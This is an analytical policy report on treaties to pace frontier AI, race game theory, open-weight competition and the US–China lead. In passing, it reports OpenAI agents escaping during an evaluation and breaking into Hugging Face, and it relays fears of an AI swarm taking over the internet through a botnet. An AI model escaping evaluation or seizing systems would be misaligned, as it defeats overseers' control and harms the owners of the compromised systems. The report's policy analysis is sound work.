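
Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement can't stop people from using published weights. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them were open. The agreement would instead limit post-training, meaning any further training of a finished model, to 10²³ operations.

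Someone could train V3 on another 45 billion tokens before reaching 10²² operations and needing approval, by the same rule of thumb that gives its original training compute. DeepSeek's distillation experiment used 800,000 examples, which would fit within that limit even if each were 50,000 tokens long. Removing a model's safeguards would fit easily. The cap may achieve its purpose of stopping an old model from becoming a superintelligence, but it would do little to stop hackers.

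The chip rules would affect some existing models more than the training rules would. The 16 H100s that a person could keep outside a monitored facility have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and K3 takes up 1,560. Somebody could compress K3 further or run it slowly from ordinary memory, but most people who wanted to run it at normal speed would need a monitored cluster. Inspectors there would be looking for forbidden training, though, not for malicious users.

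The agreement limits how large a model developers may train, and the book's version does not separately ban publishing the result. A developer could still release a new open model that is small, or one trained with approved methods just below the limit, but it could not lawfully publish a successor to K3 trained on a larger scale than V3.

Scher and colleagues warn that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model could cause a catastrophe simply by being run, governments would have to control the use of chips for running models as well as training them, which would be far more intrusive. They could start with the developer if the model were closed, but if it were open they would have to watch everyone with enough chips to run it. The decision to leave existing weights alone is harder to defend now than it was in 2025, because open models have become stronger in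 the year since.

### The costs, and the slow way in

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. A government could also abuse its new powers to monitor chips and researchers. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and accept that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. They still support it because they think racing towards superintelligence is even riskier. One risk of such a race is authoritarian rule, since whoever controlled a superintelligent system might have unrivalled economic and military power.

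Whether that trade is worth making depends mostly on how likely extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify the halt. A reader who thinks the chance is tiny, or that safety research will keep up, would be accepting large, certain losses for little in return. Someone mainly worried about cyber attacks might also prefer a narrower rule on releasing cyber-capable models, since this agreement leaves existing ones in use.

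Nearly every country would have to join. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. They expect the two powers to bring in most others through security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. If those failed, the book's version would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb chips belonging to any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. A non-member that only published a strong open model might not count as trying to build superintelligence, although its model would help everyone who was.

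Since no government is ready to sign, Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would start by tracking chips and issuing a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance before the full agreement took effect. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would fit early in this sequence. Scher and colleagues list working with China on standards for open weights and biological weapons among the steps governments could take immediately.

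If governments negotiate slowly, developers may release open models in the meantime that no one can recall once the agreement takes effect. A closed model released during the negotiations could still come under the agreement, because its developer could withdraw it. If governments want the gradual route to work, it would make sense for them to agree on rules for releasing dangerous open models well before they agree on chips.

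### How would the limits end?

Most proposals for limits describe how the limits would begin in much more detail than how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers what would persuade the parties to relax them. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute, while some countries with weaker but still significant AI capabilities remain outside the agreement. The parties could raise the cap in steps as conditions improved.

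To agree on when to raise a limit, the parties need to know why they imposed it. Some may fear AI that escapes human control, others engineered pandemics, the failure of nuclear deterrence or mass unemployment. A safety breakthrough that satisfied one government might not address another's main worry. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the Paris Agreement and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

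Finke considers several conditions for lifting the limits and finds a weakness in each. With a fixed end date, developers could spend the last months preparing to race. If the parties waited for a period without serious AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. The parties could defer to a council of experts, but governments may not share the experts' attitude to risk. A single global AI project would remove the race between companies, but it could become more powerful than any of the states that created it. Evidence that society is prepared would be the most accurate guide, but nobody has worked out how to define it.

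Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to write the conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the limits for two more or let them end. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might not be long enough, and their agreement has no end date.

Any condition based on safeguards is harder to apply to open models. For example, the parties could pay people to spend thousands of hours trying to make a model produce harmful output. If the testers failed, the parties might reasonably raise the cap for closed models. The same result would be weak evidence that an open model is safe, since its users can remove the safeguards. For open models, the parties would need evidence about what the model can do without safeguards, or about how well hospitals, banks and power companies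 could cope with its misuse. They might have to relax the limits for closed models first.

The rules on leaving early raise a similar problem. Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips, the signatories would have time to respond before it could use them. But that country could rent chips and train published weights further instead of building a new model from scratch. The signatories might then want a shorter notice period, which would make the agreement easier to abandon. Scher and colleagues would instead require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters.

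The table compares the designs. Where a proposal has no rule for open weights, the entry gives the likely effect of its other rules.

| Design | Who has to join | Weights already public | New open releases | One capable non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of emergency plans (Mengesha) | Any willing group | Members plan their response to misuse | No limit | Members still benefit from one another's plans |
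| Certification of countries (Trager and others) | No fixed minimum, but large markets matter | Copies remain; members can block commercial use | Depend on the certified standards; large training runs need a licence | Loses trade with members but can still publish for free |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | As many states as possible, including the main AI powers | Copies remain; inspectors can watch large chip clusters | Allowed if training kept to the limits | Could supply everyone, so members deny it chips |
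| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | At least the United States and China | No rule | Audits during training, but no rule on publication | Could publish a model that members would have paused |
| Halt before superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Use continues; no further training above 10²³ operations | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed from 10²² | Could defeat the agreement, so members use sanctions and then stronger measures |
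| Five-year cap on compute (Finke) | Assumes NATO members and China | No rule | No training above the cap until members raise it | Gives members grounds to leave with four months' notice |

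## Does competition from cheap models weaken the incentive to cooperate?

A developer outside an agreement can undermine it without reaching the frontier, by taking customers from the developers who keep to it. A small example shows how much business it has to take. Suppose two developers each choose either to be careful, which means spending time on tests and safeguards, or to be fast. The payoffs for each outcome are illustrative and don't estimate any real company's position. They cover everything a developer cares about, including profit and the chance of a disaster that would hurt it too.

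| A developer's own payoff | If the other is careful | If the other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 2 |
| Fast | 8 | 4 |

Each developer gains 2 by going fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore go fast and get 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described among AI labs. Both would get 6 if they agreed to be careful, but the agreement would have to be binding, because either could get 8 by breaking it while the other keeps it. A fine of more than 2 would remove that temptation.

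### An outsider takes some of the business

Now add a third developer, which publishes an open model and hasn't signed. It takes business worth L from each careful signatory, because some customers would rather have a cheap model now than wait for a tested one. L includes only the business lost by being careful, since customers who would switch to the cheap model anyway don't affect the decision to sign.

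A careful signatory now gets 6 − L. Two developers who race still get 4, so signing pays only if:

6 − L > 4, which means L < 2

If L is 1, the agreement is worth half as much to each signatory as before. If L is 3, both do better by racing, so neither will sign. Even when signing is still worthwhile, the agreement is harder to enforce. A signatory that cheats gets 8 and one that complies gets 6 − L, so the fine now has to exceed 2 + L to deter cheating.

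An outsider's cheap model would take the same business even if its weights were closed. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* counted low-priced releases from Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot within eight days in July 2026, and Meta's was closed. An American law could bring Meta and SpaceX into an agreement, but Moonshot would join only if China required it to or if it wanted to.

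### Wide release also makes racing more dangerous

When every developer moves fast, powerful open models arrive sooner, and criminals get them too. Suppose this harm reduces each of the two original developers' payoff from racing from 4 to 4 − H. If H is 2, that payoff is only 2, and each of them would gain 4 from an agreement that included everybody, twice as much as in the first example.

An agreement without the outsider may be no easier to reach than before. If the outsider would publish the same dangerous model whatever the two developers did, they would suffer the harm whether or not they signed. The harm therefore doesn't affect their decision, and signing is still worthwhile only if L is below 2. Better open models probably raise both H and L. If so, the need for a universal agreement grows, but the smaller agreement the two developers could sign today stops being worthwhile once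 L reaches 2.

The answer changes if the outsider depends on the signatories' work. Chinese labs owe part of their speed to distillation, and slower leaders would leave less to copy. Suppose that a fraction k of the harm remains even when both signatories are careful. Then signing pays if:

L < 2 + (1 − k) × H

The table uses L = 3 and H = 2 wherever they apply.

| Situation | Payoff if both are fast | Payoff if both sign | Gain from signing |
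|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Outsider takes business but adds no harm | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Outsider publishes the dangerous model regardless (k = 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Outsider can't build it without the others' work (k = 0) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Outsider joins and is careful too | 2 | 6 | 4 |

So the two signatories strongly want the outsider to join. The outsider's own incentive depends on what they would do without it. If L is 3 and they would refuse to sign alone, it gains nothing by staying out, because there are no careful rivals to take customers from. If L is 1, they would sign anyway, and the outsider could take customers from both while benefiting from the safety they provide. A weak outsider therefore has more reason to stay out than a strong one.

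The signatories could pay an open-model developer to join the agreement. Business that a closed developer loses may be worth much less to a developer that gives its model away, so a payment smaller than the signatories' losses might be enough. They could also offer chips, which a Chinese developer might prefer to money.

### How the number of teams changes the risk

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, not to win customers. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

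A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1 ÷ n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at s = µ ÷ (e × n). Therefore:

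probability of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
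| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams generally make the race more dangerous, and so does more information. A leader has a reason to cut corners if it can see a rival close behind but not if it can see a wide gap, and close races are common enough that this information raises the overall risk. However, extra teams reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At µ = 10, for example, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is seldom weak.

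Reducing enmity works in every case. With five teams that know nothing, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

An open developer that stays half a year behind has almost no chance of finishing first, so it isn't really an extra team in the race model. That model has a single prize, and a cheap follower earns its money after another team has won it. The payoff example fits Kimi K3 better. The race model would apply if companies that couldn't otherwise get near the frontier could reach it using published weights and methods.

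### Openness and the room to pause

Bostrom thought that openness would weaken the incentive to cooperate. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he examined what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and ideas, which is a broader kind of openness than releasing weights. If everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front.

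A leader in a close race couldn't easily pause to work on safety. If designing and testing a control method took six months after the AI itself worked, a team that did the work might lose the lead to a less careful one. The leader also couldn't accept a safety method that made the AI worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. And the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

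Bostrom's six-month figure was hypothetical, but it is close to the capability lag measured in 2026. A developer that stopped for that long might lose its whole lead over open models. Bostrom also saw a benefit in a closer race, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI.

Some early critics of openness have since softened. A footnote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* recalls that its author and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open, in 2016, because they assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had the algorithm could be a frontier lab. Today most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one, since that takes far more computing power. This weakens Bostrom's argument less than most, because he had already named computing power as something that would still separate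 developers.

### Newer models, and a puzzle about information

Work from the past year has mostly refined these results. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which splitting the industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which supports the older finding about the number of developers. The paper's own model separates the reasons that developers race, including their impatience, the harm that falls on others and the contest itself. In those terms, an outsider intensifies the contest if it takes customers and adds to the harm if it publishes dangerous weights.

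The same review describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time, and share the risk of a disaster. They race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safer, because they were describing teams with no agreement. Such a team has a reason to cut corners if it knows a rival is close, whereas firms trying to hold back together need to know that the other firm is holding back too. A government that shares test results with a rival could therefore make things worse if no agreement follows, but it can hardly reach an agreement without sharing something. Published weights let anyone measure what an open developer has released, though not what it is still training.

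*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two players, and assumes that they are identical and learn about safety at the same fixed rate. The paper acknowledges that the real race may have more players, including companies and smaller states. A cheap follower also breaks the assumption that the players are identical, because it may not have the leader's costs and doesn't have to win.

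### What people do when they play the game

People don't always choose what the equations predict, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a race in which each player chose safe or unsafe development every round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, describes the rules. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. Unsafe development always earns more in the round itself, but each unsafe choice adds to a player's risk of losing everything at the end, including any prize.

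The experimenters capped that risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. They concluded that participants' attitudes to risk alone couldn't explain the unsafe choices. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. They recommend that policy reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, as well as addressing the risk that each developer runs.

If company executives react in the same way, a cheap rival could make them less careful even when it has taken few of their customers. That is a big "if", because the participants were playing an idealised game without investors or a safety team to answer to. The game also put the risk of unsafe development on the player who chose it. Much of the harm from a dangerous open model would fall on strangers, so its developer may have less reason to be careful than the participants had. (*Humans Are More Diverse* had frontier language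 models play too, and found their strategies more extreme than people's, so they would make poor stand-ins for executives.)

### Do cheap models slow the race instead?

On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, Dean Ball wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). He argues in the post, which onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, that open models deter spending on AI infrastructure. If a free model soon matches each expensive one, investors have less reason to fund the next.

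Ball was talking about progress at the frontier. According to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Ball accepts that open models spread existing capabilities about as fast as closed ones do. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that putting AI to use is a form of acceleration too. Frontier progress is the relevant measure for an agreement on pacing, but an agreement on misuse has to take adoption seriously, because wide adoption includes adoption by criminals.

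Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, agreed with Ball in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that thinner margins leave the closed labs with less profit to reinvest, and that investors who expect thin margins will offer less money. They disagree about whether this is bad. Ball fears a world in which the state provides AI as a public good, which he calls a "dystopian hellscape". Lambert thinks a slower frontier would be good for society because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities. The agreement between an employee of a closed lab and a builder of open models is some evidence that thinner margins reduce the labs' funding. But neither of them measured the effect, and Lambert doesn't expect it to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the most valuable companies in the world.

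In the race model, e falls if open models soon catch up with whoever wins, because winning is then worth less compared with losing. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on e × n, where n is the number of teams. Going from two teams to five would multiply that product by 2.5, and a fall in e from 1 to 0.4 would exactly cancel the increase. Falling profit margins might lower e that much for companies, but they would lower it much less for a government, which fears a rival state for reasons that have little to do with profit.

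Bostrom considered the economics in 2017 and found no general answer. A firm that can't profit exclusively from its ideas has less reason to invest in them. But it may still do research to keep its skills up, to gain a short lead before others copy it, or to sell something else, such as technical support for software it gives away.

### Are margins really under pressure?

Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* argues that open models may threaten the leading labs' margins less than people think. A model with free weights still costs money to run, and K3's lower price per token may not save money because K3 reportedly uses many more tokens to reach an answer.

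The Stratechery article uses a simple commodity market to show why suppliers' costs matter. Three suppliers can each make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers want 25 units at $20. The cheapest supplier earns $10 on every unit, the next earns $5 and the last earns nothing. According to Stratechery, Anthropic and OpenAI probably have among the lowest costs for an answer of a given quality, so they could remain profitable even if many models gave equally good answers. At present, demand for frontier models exceeds the available computing power, which keeps prices high. Moonshot also ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of K3's launch.

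If Stratechery is right, Ball and Lambert have overestimated how much open models slow investment. But L is also smaller than the alarm about K3 implied, which makes an agreement among the leading labs more feasible. This could change when more data centres open. Stratechery expects prices to fall then and the labs to make up for it by selling more.

The financial evidence is mixed. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and its first operating profit, of about $559 million. Revenue would have more than doubled in one quarter, so the company does not appear to be losing its customers to cheap models. But the profit is only about 5% of revenue, and losing that share of sales would have eliminated it if costs had stayed the same. The quarter also ended before K3 appeared, so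 these figures don't show the effect of competition from it.

Chinese open models handled around 61% of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in spring 2026, according to Chizhik. Their share of spending was smaller, because they cost less per token and some need more tokens for the same job.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that competitive pressure currently falls mainly on the models and less on the services that companies build around them. A lab that depends on selling access to its model could still lose its margin before it has anything else to sell. Bond traders seem to think that openness matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term bond markets moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases. But the paper can't establish whether the traders had investment, growth or the risk of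 human extinction in mind, so the result doesn't favour either side of the argument.

### Slower investment, faster releases

Thin margins may push a lab to release a finished model sooner, even if they slow investment in the next one. Ball himself made this point in June when criticising the US government's restrictions on new models. He wrote that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" (quoted in Willison 2026).

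If a developer earns a model's premium evenly over the 28 weeks before an open model matches it, delaying the release by four weeks for tests costs a seventh of that premium. If open models caught up in 14 weeks, the same delay would cost two-sevenths. The loss would be smaller if the open model's developer had to wait for the release to distil the model, because delaying the release would also delay the copy.

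So cheap models could give society more time between generations of AI, as Lambert argues, and still lead developers to spend less of that time on tests. Falling investment would somewhat help a treaty that limits training compute, but a treaty that requires pre-release tests would meet more resistance because each week of testing would cost more.

### Has safety work suffered?

There is little direct evidence on safety spending, testing time and release dates. Price competition may plausibly have reduced safety work, but nobody cited here has shown that it did.

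In their July petition, the employees blamed competitive pressure in general and didn't separate cheap open models from the rivalry among the leading labs. Mengesha gives a reason to expect too little safety work with or without cheap models, which is that the developer that slows down or narrows a release takes the loss, while the benefits spread to everyone. Companies also like vague commitments because these give them bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Anthropic's clause about lowering safeguards after a rival has gone without them is the clearest written link between a rival's conduct and a lab's own precautions, but it covers future cases and doesn't show that Anthropic has lowered any safeguards because of an open model.

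Release counts show no obvious slowdown. NDTV cites a Nikkei tally in which ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and puts the major American labs at 10 to 12 or more that month, including updates and variants. These counts don't measure how long companies tested each model before releasing it, and one month of data isn't enough to establish a trend.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in the spring of 2026, even though cheap Chinese models were already popular. But no open model could match Mythos at hacking, so Anthropic risked losing few customers to open models. A lab would find it harder to hold back a model that an open developer was about to equal.

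To answer the question, researchers would need to know each lab's safety budget and how much time passed between the end of training and release, from before R1 to after K3. Even then the comparison would be difficult, because models became much more dangerous over the same period and governments began asking to see them before release. Testing may have grown longer for those reasons and still be shorter than it would have been without cheap competitors.

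## If the United States slowed down, would Chinese developers overtake it?

A slowdown of a few months probably wouldn't let Chinese developers overtake American ones, because they learn so much from American models that they would slow down too. They might well overtake them if the slowdown lasted two years. The disagreement is mostly about how much an American slowdown would delay Chinese developers, and how much of its lead the United States can safely lose.

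### Amodei's limit

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were so weak that looking for dangers in them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on safety work.

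The first of Amodei's three steps is to place outside evaluators permanently inside each frontier company to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. The Indian Express reported that they would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, perhaps starting with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. A mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, might come later. Amodei doubts that a full global pause is possible, because compliance would be so hard to verify.

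Amodei writes that the second step, slowing down within democracies, "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He fears that if American companies slowed by more than that lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He warns, as quoted in *The Race to What* (Bauschard, 2026), that those projects would run safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

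Amodei already held this view in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk in an interview that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In November 2026 he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and still wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

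### What the employees asked for

The July petition by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Some coverage made the petition sound stronger than it was. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down. But in the passage CNN quoted, they asked for support in developing tools that can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) made clear that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.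 OpenAI's endorsement was similarly conditional. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reported the company as saying that development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded a little more urgent. Axios reported that he said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

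The U.S. government could have a reliable way to slow its AI companies down and still be afraid to use it, because Chinese developers might overtake them.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Amodei's limit is correct if Chinese developers carry on at the same speed whatever American developers do. To see what happens if they don't, let G be the American lead in months. Let d be the length of the slowdown, meaning how much later than otherwise American labs reach a given capability. Working at half speed for a year, for example, gives a d of 6. Finally, let f be the share of the slowdown that carries over to the followers. Then:

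remaining lead = G − d(1 − f)

The table shows how much of three estimated leads would remain after a six-month slowdown. The leads are the low end of the British estimate for open models on cyber tasks, Epoch AI's average for Chinese models, and ChinaTalk's estimate when unreleased American models are counted.

| Starting lead | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | 4 |
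| 7 months | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 months | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose a slowdown delays American developers by some number of months and Chinese developers by a fraction f of that. If the American lead is G months, the United States can slow down by up to G ÷ (1 − f) months before losing it. With a seven-month lead, the limit is 7 months if Chinese developers don't slow down at all (f = 0), which is Amodei's case. It is 14 months if they are delayed half as long as American developers (f = 0.5), and there is no limit if they are delayed equally (f = 1).

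In December 2026 ChinaTalk published a reply to the fear that China would take the lead, concluding that f is well above zero. By its estimate, Chinese labs are 6–7 months behind American labs, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't draft off American work through distillation and other means. On those figures, drafting cuts the gap by about half.

Suppose drafting always closes half of that distance, whatever its size. A six-month slowdown would cut it from 14 months to 8, and drafting would then leave a lead of 4 months, the same as the table gives for f = 0.5. The lead would disappear after a 14-month slowdown, when the American labs would be level with where the Chinese labs could have got by themselves.

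This is awkward for the policies that Amodei recommends. If the United States stopped all drafting, its lead would grow to 14 months, but f would fall to zero because Chinese labs would no longer depend on American ones. The lead after a six-month slowdown would be 8 months instead of 4, but the longest possible slowdown would still be 14 months. To make a longer slowdown possible, the United States would have to reduce what Chinese labs can do on their own, and limits on chips are more likely to do that than defences against distillation.

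These results depend on a shaky estimate of how much drafting helps. If American labs lead almost entirely because they have more chips, f is close to zero and Amodei's limit of about seven months is right after all.

### What would keep Chinese labs moving

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would keep advancing at first, because they are about seven months behind and would still have published American models to catch up with. In the first few months f would therefore be low, and it would rise as Chinese labs ran out of American models to copy.

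A Chinese lab that does more of its own research would also lose less from an American slowdown. ByteDance, whose founder forbade distillation, would presumably slow less than MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. More chips would help Chinese labs run their own experiments and long training runs. But so far, American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk.

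Theft would reduce f further. A spy who steals the weights of an unreleased model gives the follower the whole model at once, even if the leader has stopped publishing. Ideas also leak in more innocent ways, such as at the San Francisco house parties that ChinaTalk mentions.

Coding is probably where Chinese labs could most easily keep improving without American models. Alibaba's distillation campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks, and Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions, according to ChinaTalk. A lab can train a model on Claude's visible actions and then improve it with its own reinforcement learning, so it needs the American model to get started but not for every later step.

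AI research is largely software work, so a model that codes well can help build its successor. A Chinese lab whose models did much of its research would need American models less, and f could fall towards zero just as a slowdown became most urgent. This possibility is the most serious difficulty for ChinaTalk's conclusion, and it means that estimates of f from 2026 may soon be out of date.

### Fewer chips, or a later release?

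"Slowing down" can mean limiting what labs use to build models, or making them wait to release finished models. ChinaTalk treats these as separate scenarios because they have opposite effects on the true lead.

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs, such as caps on computing power and restrictions on using AI to automate AI research, to use up much of the American lead but not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power, so a lab that gives up half of its chips doesn't lose half of its progress. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead, as estimated earlier, giving up half of their computing power would set the leading American labs back 3.25 months, and giving up three-quarters would set them back 6.5. Labs that began with 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals would still have 4 times as much after the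 larger cut.

Ordinary safety rules would slow a lab far less than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of safety advocates' concrete demands at perhaps 1–2%. If the rules took 2% of a lab's computing power, the lab would lose about three days by the same estimate. The effect of a ban on automated research is harder to estimate. If Amodei is right that automation has greatly sped up progress, giving it up could slow a lab much more than giving up chips.

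Delaying a model's release doesn't slow progress inside the lab. The leader keeps working with its newest models, while followers must wait to learn from them. ChinaTalk therefore expects the true gap to hold and perhaps widen. In its example, learning from American models saves China about six months, and American labs delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese labs then lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap between the best models on each side may hardly change.

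The next table compares a six-month slowdown with a six-month release delay. In both cases, the true American lead starts at nine months, but customers see a lead of only seven because American labs keep their newest models private for about two months.

| Share carried over to followers | Lead that customers see, either way | True lead after a slowdown | True lead after a release delay |
|---|---|---|---|
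| f = 0 | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months |
| f = 0.5 | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| f = 1 | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |

Someone who compared only the models on sale couldn't tell the two policies apart. At f = 0.5, Chinese models would seem to have closed nearly half the gap under a release delay, even though the true US lead had grown by three months. Officials who rely on public benchmarks might abandon the policy while it was working.

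The two policies also protect against different dangers. A release delay can help against criminal misuse of a new model by giving banks and power companies time to prepare, if the lab warns them or lets them use the model early. It does much less about accidents inside the lab. A later release date would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping during an evaluation. ChinaTalk points out that a release delay isn't pacing at all, because capabilities keep growing at the same rate. Addressing Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement would require limits on what labs do before release.

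ChinaTalk expects that release delays would still cost American labs revenue, but doubts that all of the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies.

### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, thinks better measurements won't settle the argument. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the United States should use tighter export controls and measures against distillation to get further ahead, so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is always "the larger, the better". Amodei doesn't give a number either, and wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

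Her objection fits into the arithmetic. Suppose the government insists on keeping a lead of at least M months. The longest slowdown it will accept is then:

d = (G − M) ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose the US lead is seven months (G = 7) and shrinks by half a month for each month of slowdown (f = 0.5). A government willing to accept a four-month lead could then slow down for six months, but one that insisted on keeping all seven months of its lead could not slow down at all. If new export controls raised the lead to 12 months and officials then decided that 12 was the minimum, they still could not slow down.

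Qian blames this on fears about China's other strengths. One is talent, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Another is electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but its industry uses almost two-thirds of that supply, and power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. People also worry about China's stores of data, but Chinese and American labs train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

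These facts support her view that China is unlikely to surge ahead during a short slowdown. They are weaker evidence about what would happen five years from now, when China may make better chips. A government could answer her main objection by choosing M in advance and promising to slow down for as long as the lead stayed above M. It would need to allow a margin for error, because estimates of the lead differ by several months depending on the method.

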